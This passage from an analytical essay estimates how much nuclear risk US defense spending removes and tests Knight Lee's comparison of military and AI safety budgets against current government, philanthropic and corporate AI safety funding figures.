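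Peltier's job counts don't show how much of the budget buys jobs, because they don't include what Congress would pay for each one. At 4.83 jobs per $1 million, the 2026 budget supports about 4.9 million jobs. If legislators would pay $5,000 a year for each job, employment accounts for 2.4 percent of the budget, and if they would pay $50,000, it accounts for 24 percent. It might also be right to compare these jobs with those the same money would support elsewhere. Spent on education, it would support about 8.4 million more jobs, so by that standard employment is a reason to spend less on defense.

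The implied value of preventing a catastrophe depends on the last dollars spent, so even a reliable estimate of how much of the whole budget buys jobs, industry and prestige wouldn't determine it. If Congress funds the most important forces first and then bargains over the rest, local interests could explain 5 percent of the total but most of the final $10 billion. Congress's additions to the Pentagon's request suggest this happens, since they come after the Pentagon has asked for what it wants most. But the final $10 billion could also include munitions that the services badly need, and the budget tables don't show which items Congress would have dropped with less to spend.

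## How much danger does the spending remove?

Analysts couldn't calculate a price per life even if they settled every dispute about joint costs and agreed that nuclear deterrence cost the United States $65.9 billion in 2025. They would also need to know how much danger the spending removed, and published estimates give only the residual risk, the danger that remains with the forces in place.

Suppose a nuclear war would kill 100 million people and the residual risk of one is 0.4 percent a year. If the risk without the forces would be 0.5 percent, the forces lower it by 0.1 percentage points and save an average of 100,000 lives a year, at $659,000 each. If the risk without them would be 2 percent, they lower it by 1.6 points and save an average of 1.6 million lives a year, at about $41,000 each. The cost per life differs by a factor of 16, although the budget and the residual risk are the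 same.

### Estimates of the risk that remains

Martin Hellman, an engineering professor at Stanford, published an early quantitative estimate in 2008. It covers only one path to nuclear war, a crisis over Cuba like the one in 1962. Hellman (2012), in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the calculation, which has four steps:

1. Three events between 1960 and 2010 could have started such a crisis, a rate of 6 percent a year.
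2. One of the three did start one, so the yearly chance of a crisis is 2 percent.
3. The chance that a crisis leads someone to use a nuclear weapon is 10 to 50 percent.
4. The chance that this leads to full-scale war is also 10 to 50 percent.

Multiplying the four gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year. Hellman compares this to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants.

The first two steps rely on history and the last two on judgment. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 percent. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the White House hadn't known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had given little thought to whether there were battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. With Bundy's figure, the low end of the range would be 0.002 percent. Hellman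 calls the range a lower bound because crises elsewhere could also lead to war, but that holds only if the probabilities he chose for Cuba aren't too high.

Hellman's later estimates are higher. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* considers near misses from many crises and puts the risk of a major nuclear war at about 1 percent a year. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is about 1 percent a year before the war and 17 percent during it. Other commentators gave figures of 10 to 25 percent at about that time. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* warned that some of them had probably inflated their numbers to press policymakers into acting.

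Luisa Rodriguez combined several sources for the research group Rethink Priorities (2019) and arrived at 1.1 percent a year for any nuclear war and 0.38 percent for one between the United States and Russia. The second figure equals the simple average of three others:

- 0.9 percent, from a model of false alarms that might lead either country to launch by mistake
- 0.24 percent, from a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts
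- 0.01 percent, from forecasts made in 2018 by "superforecasters," people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments

The highest estimate is 90 times the lowest and accounts for most of the average. A geometric mean, which gives less weight to a single high estimate, would be 0.13 percent. Rodriguez warns that the results are "deceptively precise."

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) reports a more recent survey, the largest of nuclear experts. Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert answered 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The table converts these and other long-range forecasts to a constant yearly rate. It includes estimates from *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (Shulman and Thornley)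 and *Russia Ukraine Conflict Forecasting Nuclear Risk in 2022* (professional forecasters at the website Metaculus).

| Source | Event | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, later estimate | Major nuclear war | About 1% |
| Hellman, 2008 estimate | Full-scale war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% |
| Metaculus forecasters | US and Russia each launch at least 100 warheads | 0.35% |
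| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |
| Shulman and Thornley | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.03% |

Medians and averages hide how much individual forecasters disagree. In 2005, the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ran from 0 to 100 percent. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and forecasters estimated how hypothetical crises with North Korea, Russia or China might escalate. Their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war in one China scenario differed by 20 orders of magnitude. Participants' estimates of the chance of escalation were unrelated to their areas of expertise.

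A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed these methods in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) but didn't try to estimate the size of the risk. The report finds little direct evidence for any probability of nuclear war and suggests that decision makers may learn more from comparing the risk under different policies than from an absolute figure. An implied price also requires that comparison. But the committee lists whether a policy raises or lowers the risk among the assumptions that analysts make, and an analysis that assumes the forces make the country safer can't test whether they do.

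### The missing estimate

An estimate of the risk without the forces depends on which other countries are assumed to have them. If no country had nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear war would be close to zero, so the world's combined nuclear forces must raise it. The argument for them is that they prevent conventional wars between great powers.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how often those wars would happen and how bad a nuclear war would be. The Second World War killed about 80 million people. If nuclear weapons prevent one war of that size per century, they save an average of 800,000 lives a year. A 0.4 percent yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people amounts to an average of 400,000 deaths a year, so the weapons save more people than they kill. If they prevent such a war only once every two centuries, they save as many people as they kill. Shulman and Thornley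 expect a US–Russian nuclear war to kill billions, mostly through famine, though scientists disagree about how badly smoke from burning cities would damage harvests. If two billion people would die, nuclear weapons would have to prevent a war the size of the Second World War every ten years to save as many people as they kill.

The narrower question for the US budget is what would happen if the United States alone gave up its nuclear forces. Other nuclear powers would no longer fear American retaliation, which could make an attack more likely. But a war in which fewer countries fired nuclear weapons might also kill fewer people. Suppose that disarming would raise the yearly risk of nuclear war from 0.4 percent to 2 percent but lower the death toll from 100 million to 10 million. Expected deaths would fall from 400,000 a year to 200,000, even though war would be five times as likely. Scouras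 (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls this link between likelihood and consequences unusual among global catastrophic risks. An analyst therefore needs to estimate both the probability of war and its death toll, with and without US nuclear forces.

The marginal effect is just as uncertain. Scouras argues that deterrence depends on how many warheads would reach their targets after a surprise attack on the United States, which is far fewer than the whole arsenal. Advocates of "minimum deterrence" believe a few hundred weapons are enough, and cite China, Britain and France. If they are right, the last $10 billion of nuclear spending may remove almost no danger, even if the force as a whole removes a great deal. Other strategists think a country with a smaller arsenal than its rival is more likely to back down in a crisis. If so, cuts could invite challenges.

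Williams and colleagues came closest to asking the right question. They had participants estimate how much each of several policies would change the risk, counting only the policy's own effect. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 percent, and that six policies together would halve it. None of the six would abolish or expand a country's nuclear forces, but a survey could use the same method to ask how the risk would change if the US had two fewer submarines, or no nuclear force at all. The answers would still be opinions, but they would address how much risk the forces remove.

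Officials sometimes compare the danger with and without a particular decision. The Carnegie Endowment quotes former Secretary of State Antony Blinken explaining why the United States hesitated to send long-range weapons to Ukraine. He said that even a rise in the possibility of Russian nuclear use from 5 to 15 percent would have been extremely serious. Nobody has published such a comparison for the nuclear budget.

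### What history can show about deterrence

The usual evidence for deterrence is that the great powers haven't fought one another in a major war since 1945. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review made this case with a graph of wartime deaths since 1600, which appears to show a sharp drop after the invention of nuclear weapons. Scouras reports that he and his colleagues couldn't reproduce the graph from the data it cited. The graph combined incompatible databases and grouped years into periods of different lengths. When they plotted deaths year by year as a share of world population, the decades after 1945 looked much like many earlier periods. Lulls often followed major wars even before nuclear weapons.

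The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence about the size of the risk. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which makes 71 years through 2025. If the yearly risk had been 0.4 percent throughout, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for those years would have been 75 percent. If it had been 2 percent, the chance would have been 24 percent. So even if the forces did nothing and the yearly risk was 2 percent, avoiding nuclear war would not have required extraordinary luck. Hellman gives the example of the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until a crash in July 2000. Because it had made so few flights, that one crash changed it from statistically the safest airliner to the most dangerous.

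Researchers can get more cases by studying crises, but the political scientist James Fearon pointed out a selection problem. A government considering a challenge to a rival already has a rough idea of how strong the rival is. If it expects the rival to fight, it usually does nothing, and no crisis occurs. It is more likely to go ahead when it has some reason to doubt that the rival will fight, such as when it believes the rival cares little about the disputed territory. The crises in the data are therefore mostly cases in which deterrence was already in doubt.

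An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 100 countries have strong forces and 100 have weak ones.

| | Strong forces | Weak forces |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 100 | 100 |
| Countries that face a crisis | 5 | 60 |
| Countries attacked | 4 | 30 |
| Attacks as a share of crises | 80% | 50% |
| Attacks as a share of countries | 4% | 30% |

A researcher who looked only at crises would find that countries with strong forces suffered attacks more often, even though strong forces reduced attacks by 87 percent. Scouras describes an analysis with the same problem. In it, the side with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win a crisis, but the analysis leaves out every challenge that a large arsenal discouraged. It also measures who won the crisis, which is different from whether a war was avoided.

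Counting every quiet year as a success would overstate deterrence, because many governments have no wish to attack. American submarines are not the reason Canada doesn't invade the United States. To measure deterrence, a researcher would have to know which governments would have attacked if they had faced weaker forces, and governments rarely leave a record of that.

Some cases look like failures of deterrence. Ward Wilson, a critic of nuclear deterrence writing on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), complains that scholars have ignored them, whereas aviation investigators study every crash. His examples include the 1973 Middle East war and the Falkland Islands War, in which Argentina seized the islands from Britain in 1982 although only Britain had nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that nuclear weapons don't deter every conventional attack, but weaker evidence about whether they deter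 nuclear war or an invasion of Britain itself, where a nuclear response would have been much easier to believe.

### How forces can add to the danger

Some of the residual risk exists only because of the forces. All three events in Hellman's first step began with American actions, two of which were weapons programs. The United States placed missiles in Turkey in 1961, which helped cause the Cuban crisis the following year, and it later planned missile defenses in Eastern Europe that Russia strongly opposed. The third was President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again. Without the two weapons programs, Hellman's estimate would have been lower.

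Accidents are another source of danger. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two nuclear bombs completed three of its four arming steps. According to a declassified report, a single low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe. A detonation there could have killed a great many people, but it might not have started a war. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey didn't think an accidental detonation would change the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. About 15 percent of participants thought it would lower the risk, partly by shocking governments into taking more care.

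False alarms could lead more directly to war. In 1960 US early-warning systems detected the rising moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Rethink Priorities notes that some people conclude from such incidents that the world has been lucky, while others conclude that the safeguards work, since officers usually looked for a second sign of an attack and found none. Rodriguez leans slightly toward the second view but considers the evidence very weak. Either way, a false alarm can cause an American launch only if the United States has missiles.

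Conventional forces can also raise the risk of nuclear war. In a war over Taiwan, the United States might try to destroy the conventional missiles that China was firing at American ships. China has missiles and command systems that serve both conventional and nuclear missions, so the National Academies warn that China might mistake these strikes for an attack on its nuclear forces and respond with nuclear weapons. But the same American forces could also make China less likely to invade Taiwan, so they could either raise or lower the overall risk of nuclear war.

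Alliances can have mixed effects too. In 1999, during a confrontation with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general refused an order from his American NATO superior because he feared it could start a third world war. Hellman recommends strengthening the parts of US alliances that reduce risk and limiting the parts that increase it.

Supporters of deterrence can accept all of this and still argue that the forces prevent more wars than they cause. Rodriguez notes that the United States and Russia each have weapons that the other couldn't destroy in a first strike, so neither could attack without expecting retaliation. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing that the world would be safer if more countries had nuclear weapons, because nuclear powers have been reluctant to fight each other directly. India and Pakistan complicate his argument, since they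 fought a war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. But that war stayed limited, which Waltz's supporters could cite in his favor.

Evidence about accidents can't show how much danger the spending removes, because accidents, false alarms and provocations would look equally common whether the forces prevented a lot of risk or a little. Suppose the forces cause 0.3 percentage points of the 0.4 percent residual risk. If the risk without them would be 2 percent, they prevent 1.9 points and cause 0.3, for a net reduction of 1.6. If it would be 0.5 percent, they prevent 0.4 points and cause 0.3, for a net reduction of only 0.1.

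### When the net effect is close to zero

As the net reduction in risk approaches zero, even a small change in it changes the implied price enormously. The table again assumes a budget of $65.9 billion, a residual risk of 0.4 percent and a war that would kill 100 million people.

| Yearly risk without the forces | Net reduction, percentage points | Lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
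| 2% | 1.6 | 1,600,000 | $41,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.1 | 100,000 | $659,000 |
| 0.41% | 0.01 | 10,000 | $6.6 million |
| 0.4% | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 0.3% | −0.1 | −100,000 | No meaningful price |

In the last row, dividing the budget by lives saved gives −$659,000. The figure is negative because the forces would cause more deaths than they prevent, not because the country puts a negative value on a life. No positive value per life could justify buying the forces for this purpose.

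Scouras says we often don't know whether a proposed measure, such as reducing arsenals, would raise or lower the overall risk. The last few billion dollars of spending seem more likely than the whole US force to remove no danger, or even to add some. A country that gave up one submarine would still have hundreds of warheads to retaliate with.

An analyst who is unsure of the effect should also average the possible changes in risk before calculating a price per life. Suppose the forces are equally likely to lower the risk by 1.6 points or to raise it by 0.1. The average is a reduction of 0.75 points, or 750,000 lives a year at about $88,000 each. Averaging the two prices, $41,000 and −$659,000, would instead give −$309,000, which is meaningless. If the two possibilities were a reduction of 0.1 and an increase of 0.1, the average change would be zero and there would be no price to report.

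Even a correct estimate of the risk removed shows only whether the money was well spent. The value of a life that the choice implies depends on how much danger officials believed the forces removed, as in the example of the two blocs that compromised on a budget.

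## How far do comparisons with AI safety spending move when the choices change?

Knight Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, a 2025 open letter to policymakers, compares about $800 billion a year of US military spending with $0.1 billion for AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1. Lee argues that anyone who accepts this ratio must believe the risk from AI is 8,000 times smaller than the military risk, and that those who don't believe this should spend much more on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

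To turn the ratio into a probability, Lee assumes that the military dangers facing a powerful country are no worse than an 8 percent chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Dividing 8 percent by the ratio of 8,000 gives 0.001 percent, far below forecasters' estimates for AI. In a tournament that Lee cites, the median superforecaster put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100 at 2.1 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 12 percent. A survey of the public gave 5 percent.

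Lee adds that anyone who believes the risk is 0.001 percent must be 99.95 percent certain that they will never adopt the experts' view. If there were a 0.05 percent chance that further study would convince you the risk was 2 percent, that chance alone would account for the whole 0.001 percent (0.0005 × 0.02). The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to someone who holds the 0.001 percent belief. Lee infers that belief from the budget, and Congress may never have compared the two dangers.

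### Equal effect per percent or per dollar

Inferring beliefs from budgets requires assuming, as Lee does in a footnote, that extra spending is about equally effective against both risks. Lee rules out a case in which 10 percent more military spending lowers military risk by 10 percent while 10 percent more AI safety spending lowers AI risk by only 0.1 percent. On the letter's figures, a 10 percent increase is $80 billion for the military and $10 million for AI safety, so the assumption is that $10 million reduces AI risk by about the same proportion as $80 billion reduces military risk.

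Parson's formula shows why this matters. The best budget equals elasticity (the percentage cut in risk from 1 percent more spending) × probability × loss. For two catastrophes that would do equal damage,

military budget ÷ AI budget = (military elasticity ÷ AI elasticity) × (military risk ÷ AI risk).

If the elasticities are equal, they cancel, and the ratio of the budgets equals the ratio of the risks. One commenter called the letter's opening claim a non sequitur, because the right ratio of spending on two causes needn't match the ratio of their dangers. But with the footnote included, the claim follows for a government that sets its budgets this way.

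Assuming equal effectiveness per dollar leads to a very different conclusion. If the last dollar in each budget removed the same amount of risk, moving money from one to the other would gain nothing, however unequal the budgets were. If the AI risk is 5 percent and the military risk is 8 percent, then on the letter's figures the last dollars are equally effective when the military elasticity is 5,000 times the AI one (8,000 × 5 ÷ 8). Lee thinks only someone very certain that AI risk is unsolvable could believe in such a drastic difference, but anyone who thinks a dollar buys the same protection in either budget is committed to it.

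Lee's position has some merit, because the first dollars spent on a problem usually go further than later ones. A field with $0.1 billion should still have cheap opportunities that a military with $800 billion used up long ago. This is a reasonable guess based on how most fields work, but it isn't direct evidence about AI safety.

### What the critics said

The longest exchange under the letter was about what the money would buy. A commenter wrote that militaries know how to spend money effectively, by getting more of what they have and developing better versions, but that it isn't clear how to buy AI safety. Lee answered with an analogy in which a rival builds drone swarms that can destroy a country's tanks and aircraft carriers, and every defense tested against them fails. Lee argued that the country wouldn't cut its military budget a hundredfold because its experts were confused. The commenter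 still disagreed, replying that "concrete plans translate into a budget."

When pressed for a plan, Lee suggested better security at AI companies, money to implement promising but expensive safety methods, research grants, public education, and a reserve fund to compensate workers and businesses if governments had to shut AI systems down suddenly. Lee admitted that the list is vague, but the analogy with military spending seems fair, though limited, because armies have often paid for research before anyone knew what would work.

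Lee also argued that uncertainty changes the ratio very little. If AI safety spending has a 50 percent chance of working as well as military spending and a 50 percent chance of doing nothing, it is half as effective on average, so the ratio falls from 8,000 to 4,000. This is the right way to average, but it leaves out the possibility that the spending does harm.

Another commenter thought the spending might well raise the risk, because spending more on AI would obviously speed it up. Lee replied that companies were spending $200 billion to $600 billion on making AI more powerful (capabilities) and only $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion on alignment. Adding $1 billion to both would multiply alignment spending several times over and raise capabilities spending by half a percent at most. Using the low end of each range, an extra $1 billion for alignment would have to cause about $2 trillion in extra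 capabilities spending before alignment's share fell, which is hard to believe. Still, Lee assumes that relative spending determines whether alignment keeps up with capabilities. Safety research that made a powerful model reliable enough to sell could speed up its release without adding to the capabilities budget.

The same commenter objected that policymakers only need to believe that military spending is 8,000 times more helpful to their goals, which include rewarding constituents and looking good. In a democracy, they may not need to believe even that, because more military spending only has to be easier to agree on. Lee conceded that the letter probably wouldn't persuade politicians with such motives. This concession matters because if a budget reflects jobs and bargaining as well as danger, it can't show what anyone believes about the danger.

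### What governments spend

The letter's $0.1 billion is the low end of a 2023 estimate of worldwide funding, and the field has changed a great deal since. Counts of current government spending differ even for a single small office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is the US government's main body for testing advanced AI.

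FedScoop, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current budget at $11.0 million and the 2027 request at $28.0 million. The think tank IFP says CAISI's operating budget is $15 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more money, cites $55 million for all of NIST's research and measurement work on AI, including CAISI's $10 million. According to FedScoop, a House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, believes the center will eventually need closer to $100 million.

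Britain spends more. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists funding of £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year. It also has priority access to computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Other researchers use those facilities too, so most of their cost is a joint cost, and adding all of it to the institute's budget would make Britain's safety spending look more than 20 times larger.

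In October 2026 the British government announced a much bigger package of about £600 million, according to Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £621 million in itemized allocations, of which £415 million goes to four security programs. These include £70 million for a center that deals with software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield." Hackers and epidemics would be dangerous even without AI, so an analyst could count all of this money as AI safety spending or almost none of it. Announced totals may also cover several years, so they can't safely be added to a yearly budget.

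### What donors spend

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. The organization expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

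Money committed in one year may be spent over several, so commitments aren't a measure of annual spending. The 2026 grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research lab; $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI; and $160 million for Resolution, a new organization that will take time to grow. The lump sum in the 2026 defense budget may also be spent over several years.

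*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, covers 11 funders. Its figures add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives to another. The 2026 figures are partly guesses. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, is double an estimate based on the first half of the year.

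It also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, promises at least $1 billion over a year for medical research, jobs, community programs and "AI resilience," which covers children's use of AI, biosecurity and the safety of AI models. Taylor doesn't say how much each will get.

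A stricter definition gives a much smaller total. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026), a model of future donations, puts "strict" AI safety philanthropy at $0.22 billion in 2025, less than half the bulletin's total for that year and less than Coefficient Giving alone reports. The definition also affects whether government or philanthropy appears to spend more. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of how the field's research directions developed, finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Coefficient Giving's commitments have tripled since last year, so philanthropy may now be ahead again, unless one counts government programs like Britain's cyber defenses.

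### What companies spend, and what else they get for it

Company spending is the least certain part of the AI safety total. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, an unofficial estimate, puts leading AI companies' internal spending at $400 million to $700 million in 2025, out of a worldwide total of $0.7 billion to $1.25 billion. Its figure for philanthropy, $150 million to $250 million, is well below what Coefficient Giving reports for itself, so its company figure should be treated with caution too. In a 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson suggests that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If that meant 300 people who each cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), the total would be $300 million, excluding computing power.

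Much of this work has joint products, just as a bomber does. EA Crux Project's list of what the companies pay for includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This training makes the model more likely to refuse to help with a weapon. It also makes the model follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. Security keeps dangerous models away from criminals and valuable ones away from competitors. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might reveal that the model is deceiving its users, and might also help engineers find out why it keeps making a mistake.

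The accounting problem is therefore the same as for the B-21. Suppose a company spends $500 million on work it labels as safety, and would still spend $400 million of that if it cared only about selling a reliable product. The incremental cost of preventing a catastrophe is then $100 million. The stand-alone cost could be close to $500 million, because a company worried only about catastrophe might need nearly all of the same work. Ratios based on these two costs could differ by a factor of nearly five.

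Some companies pledge largely their own products. In September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion to help operators of essential US services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the pledge as subsidized access to OpenAI's cybersecurity tools.

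The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million in backing, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that only £100 million of this is public money, and that the companies are providing the other £200 million as credits and access to their models. *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* (Dina, 2026) describes a similar arrangement. Nvidia would provide computing power over five years through its own cloud partners, but nobody had signed an agreement by mid-October.

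These contributions could be very useful to recipients. But a credit may cost a company much less than its face value, and it introduces new customers to the product. Counting OpenAI's pledge in full would add more to worldwide safety spending than every donor in the bulletin gave in 2025.

Governments and investors also want things other than safety for their money. Gates and Szakal say the extra $17 million for CAISI would pay for testing AI systems for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for advancing "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors." *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety startups, from investors who expect a return.

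These other benefits can change the comparison of risks in either direction. If 90 percent of the value of the last military dollar comes from something other than preventing catastrophe, Lee's 8,000 falls to 800. If half the value of the last AI safety dollar also comes from something else, such as better products, the figure rises to 1,600. An analyst who subtracts jobs and prestige from the defense budget but counts every dollar labeled "AI safety" as spent on safety will make the two look more alike than they are.

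### The ratio under different choices

The table divides military spending by AI safety spending. The nuclear column uses CBO's estimate for 2025, which counts a quarter of the cost of most bombers. The last row uses an illustrative total of $3 billion for 2026, with $1.8 billion from donors, $1 billion from companies and $0.2 billion from governments. The company figure is the top of EA Crux Project's range for 2025 plus a year of growth at the project's estimated rate.

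| AI safety spending counted | Amount | Ratio, whole military budget | Ratio, nuclear forces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lee's figures** | | **$800 billion** | **$65.9 billion** |
| US institute | $10 million | 80,000 | 6,590 |
| Worldwide, low estimate | $0.1 billion | 8,000 | 659 |
| Worldwide, high estimate | $0.2 billion | 4,000 | 330 |
| Illustrative larger total | $1 billion | 800 | 66 |
| **Current figures** | | **$1,009.1 billion** | **$65.9 billion** |
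| CAISI, 2026 | $10 million | 101,000 | 6,590 |
| All NIST work on AI, 2026 | $55 million | 18,300 | 1,200 |
| Donors, strict count, 2025 | $0.22 billion | 4,600 | 300 |
| Donors, broad count, 2025 | $0.55 billion | 1,800 | 120 |
| Donors, broad count, 2026 | $1.8 billion | 560 | 37 |
| Illustrative worldwide total, 2026 | $3 billion | 340 | 22 |

With current figures, the ratio of military to AI safety spending runs from 22 to 101,000. Most of that range comes from the choice of AI safety budget. Replacing the whole military budget with the cost of nuclear forces divides the ratio by 15, while replacing CAISI's budget with the worldwide total divides it by 300. The disputes over tankers and bombers barely matter, because even the narrower nuclear figure of about $47 billion would lower the smallest ratio only from 22 to 16.

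Lee's ratio of 8,000 compares one country's military budget with the whole world's spending on AI safety. A consistent comparison would use either US spending on both sides or worldwide spending on both, and either would give a larger ratio. Comparing the US military with the US institute gives 80,000, but this is too high for the government as a whole, because other agencies such as the National Science Foundation also fund safety research. A worldwide comparison would add the military budgets of China, Russia and every other country to the $800 billion.

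National totals are useful for inferring what policymakers believe, since American policymakers didn't choose how much Britain or private donors would spend. Worldwide totals are useful for estimating the effect of one more dollar, which depends on how much everyone has already spent. AI safety research resembles the shared deterrence in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, because a method that makes AI safer can protect people everywhere. A government that saw donors paying for this research might spend less on it, for the same reason that Little Atlantis bought no defense.

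Proposals now before Congress wouldn't change the national ratio much. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommends $1,072.7 billion in the main defense bill alone. That is more than 10,000 times CAISI's budget even if CAISI received the $100 million that Obernolte thinks it needs. The worldwide ratio has fallen much further because safety funding has grown far faster than the military budget. Counting only donor funding for safety, the 2026 ratio is about 560, one-fourteenth of Lee's figure.

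### Narrowing the danger along with the budget

Dividing Lee's 8 percent by a ratio from the nuclear column would be a mistake, because the 8 percent covers every military danger, from invasion to nuclear war, and the $65.9 billion doesn't pay to prevent all of them. An analyst who counts only the spending for one purpose has to count only the risk which that spending is meant to reduce.

Suppose nuclear war accounts for half of the 8 percent risk. On Lee's figures, comparing the whole budget with the whole risk implies an AI risk of 0.001 percent (8 ÷ 8,000), while comparing spending on nuclear forces with nuclear risk implies 0.006 percent (4 ÷ 659). Narrowing the budget but not the risk would double the second figure to 0.012 percent. If nuclear war instead made up about 8 percent of the risk, the same as nuclear forces' share of the budget, the nuclear comparison would also give 0.001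 percent. Dividing both the budget and the risk therefore changes the implied AI risk only if the country spends more on some military dangers, relative to their size, than on others.

Narrowing the AI side raises the same issue. CAISI tests commercial systems for their potential to help with cyberattacks and with chemical or biological weapons, so its $10 million should be compared with those dangers, not with the chance that an AI system escapes human control. Lee mixes the two by asking for more money for alignment while citing forecasts of AI catastrophes from any cause. The biosecurity lab also protects against natural outbreaks, which the forecasts don't cover.

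The 8 percent is itself an assumption. In the earlier illustration, the risk of nuclear war is 0.4 percent a year, which adds up to a 26 percent chance by 2100. If the war killed 100 million people, the expected loss would be the same as from a 3 percent chance of killing one person in ten. If it killed two billion, the equivalent chance would be about 65 percent. The implied AI risk therefore depends more on whether smoke from burning cities would cause a famine than on how the cost of bombers is divided.

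The comparison also depends on timing. Lee compares yearly budgets with risks that accumulate until 2100, which treats both dangers as evenly spread over that period. If the whole AI risk fell within the next ten years, the yearly risk during that decade would be about seven times as high, and today's budget would be correspondingly smaller relative to it. But if safety spending keeps growing as it has since 2024, a single year's figure will understate what the world eventually spends.

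### What survives, and what depends on the next dollar

Under every choice in the table, the United States spends far more on its military, and on nuclear forces alone, than the whole world spends on AI safety. This holds even with a generous AI safety total that includes multiyear grants and work companies would do anyway. It is also safe to say that the nuclear budget is thousands of times larger than CAISI's.

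If the elasticities are equal, Lee's stronger conclusion, that the budgets contradict the forecasts, holds in most of the table. With a military risk of 8 percent, the whole budget implies an AI risk of at most 0.024 percent in any row of current figures, about a ninetieth of the superforecasters' estimate of 2.1 percent. With a nuclear risk equivalent to 3 percent, the smallest ratio, 22, implies an AI risk of 0.14 percent, still well below the superforecasters' estimate. The exception is a nuclear war that kills two billion people, for which the same ratio implies an AI risk of about 3 percent, above the superforecasters' estimate but below the AI experts' 12 percent.

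The figure of 8,000 doesn't hold up, and neither does the claim that policymakers must have a particular belief. They might think AI safety spending works poorly, expect someone else to pay for it, or never have compared the two budgets.

Whether to move money from the military to AI safety is a separate question that depends on what the next dollar does in each place. With the whole 2026 budget, $3 billion for AI safety, an AI risk of 5 percent and a military risk of 8 percent, the next dollar does more good in AI safety unless the military elasticity is more than about 210 times the AI one. On Lee's figures, the threshold was 5,000 times. The current split has become easier to defend as safety funding has grown.

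Whether an extra $1 billion a year reduces risk more in defense or in AI safety can depend on the elasticities assumed. For example, it would increase the defense budget by 0.1 percent and, with a military elasticity of 1, lower an 8 percent risk by about 0.008 percentage points. The same $1 billion would increase AI safety spending by a third. With an elasticity of 0.02, it would lower a 5 percent risk by about 0.029 points, more than three times as much. With an elasticity of 0.002, it would lower that risk by only 0.003 points, and the military would be the better choice.

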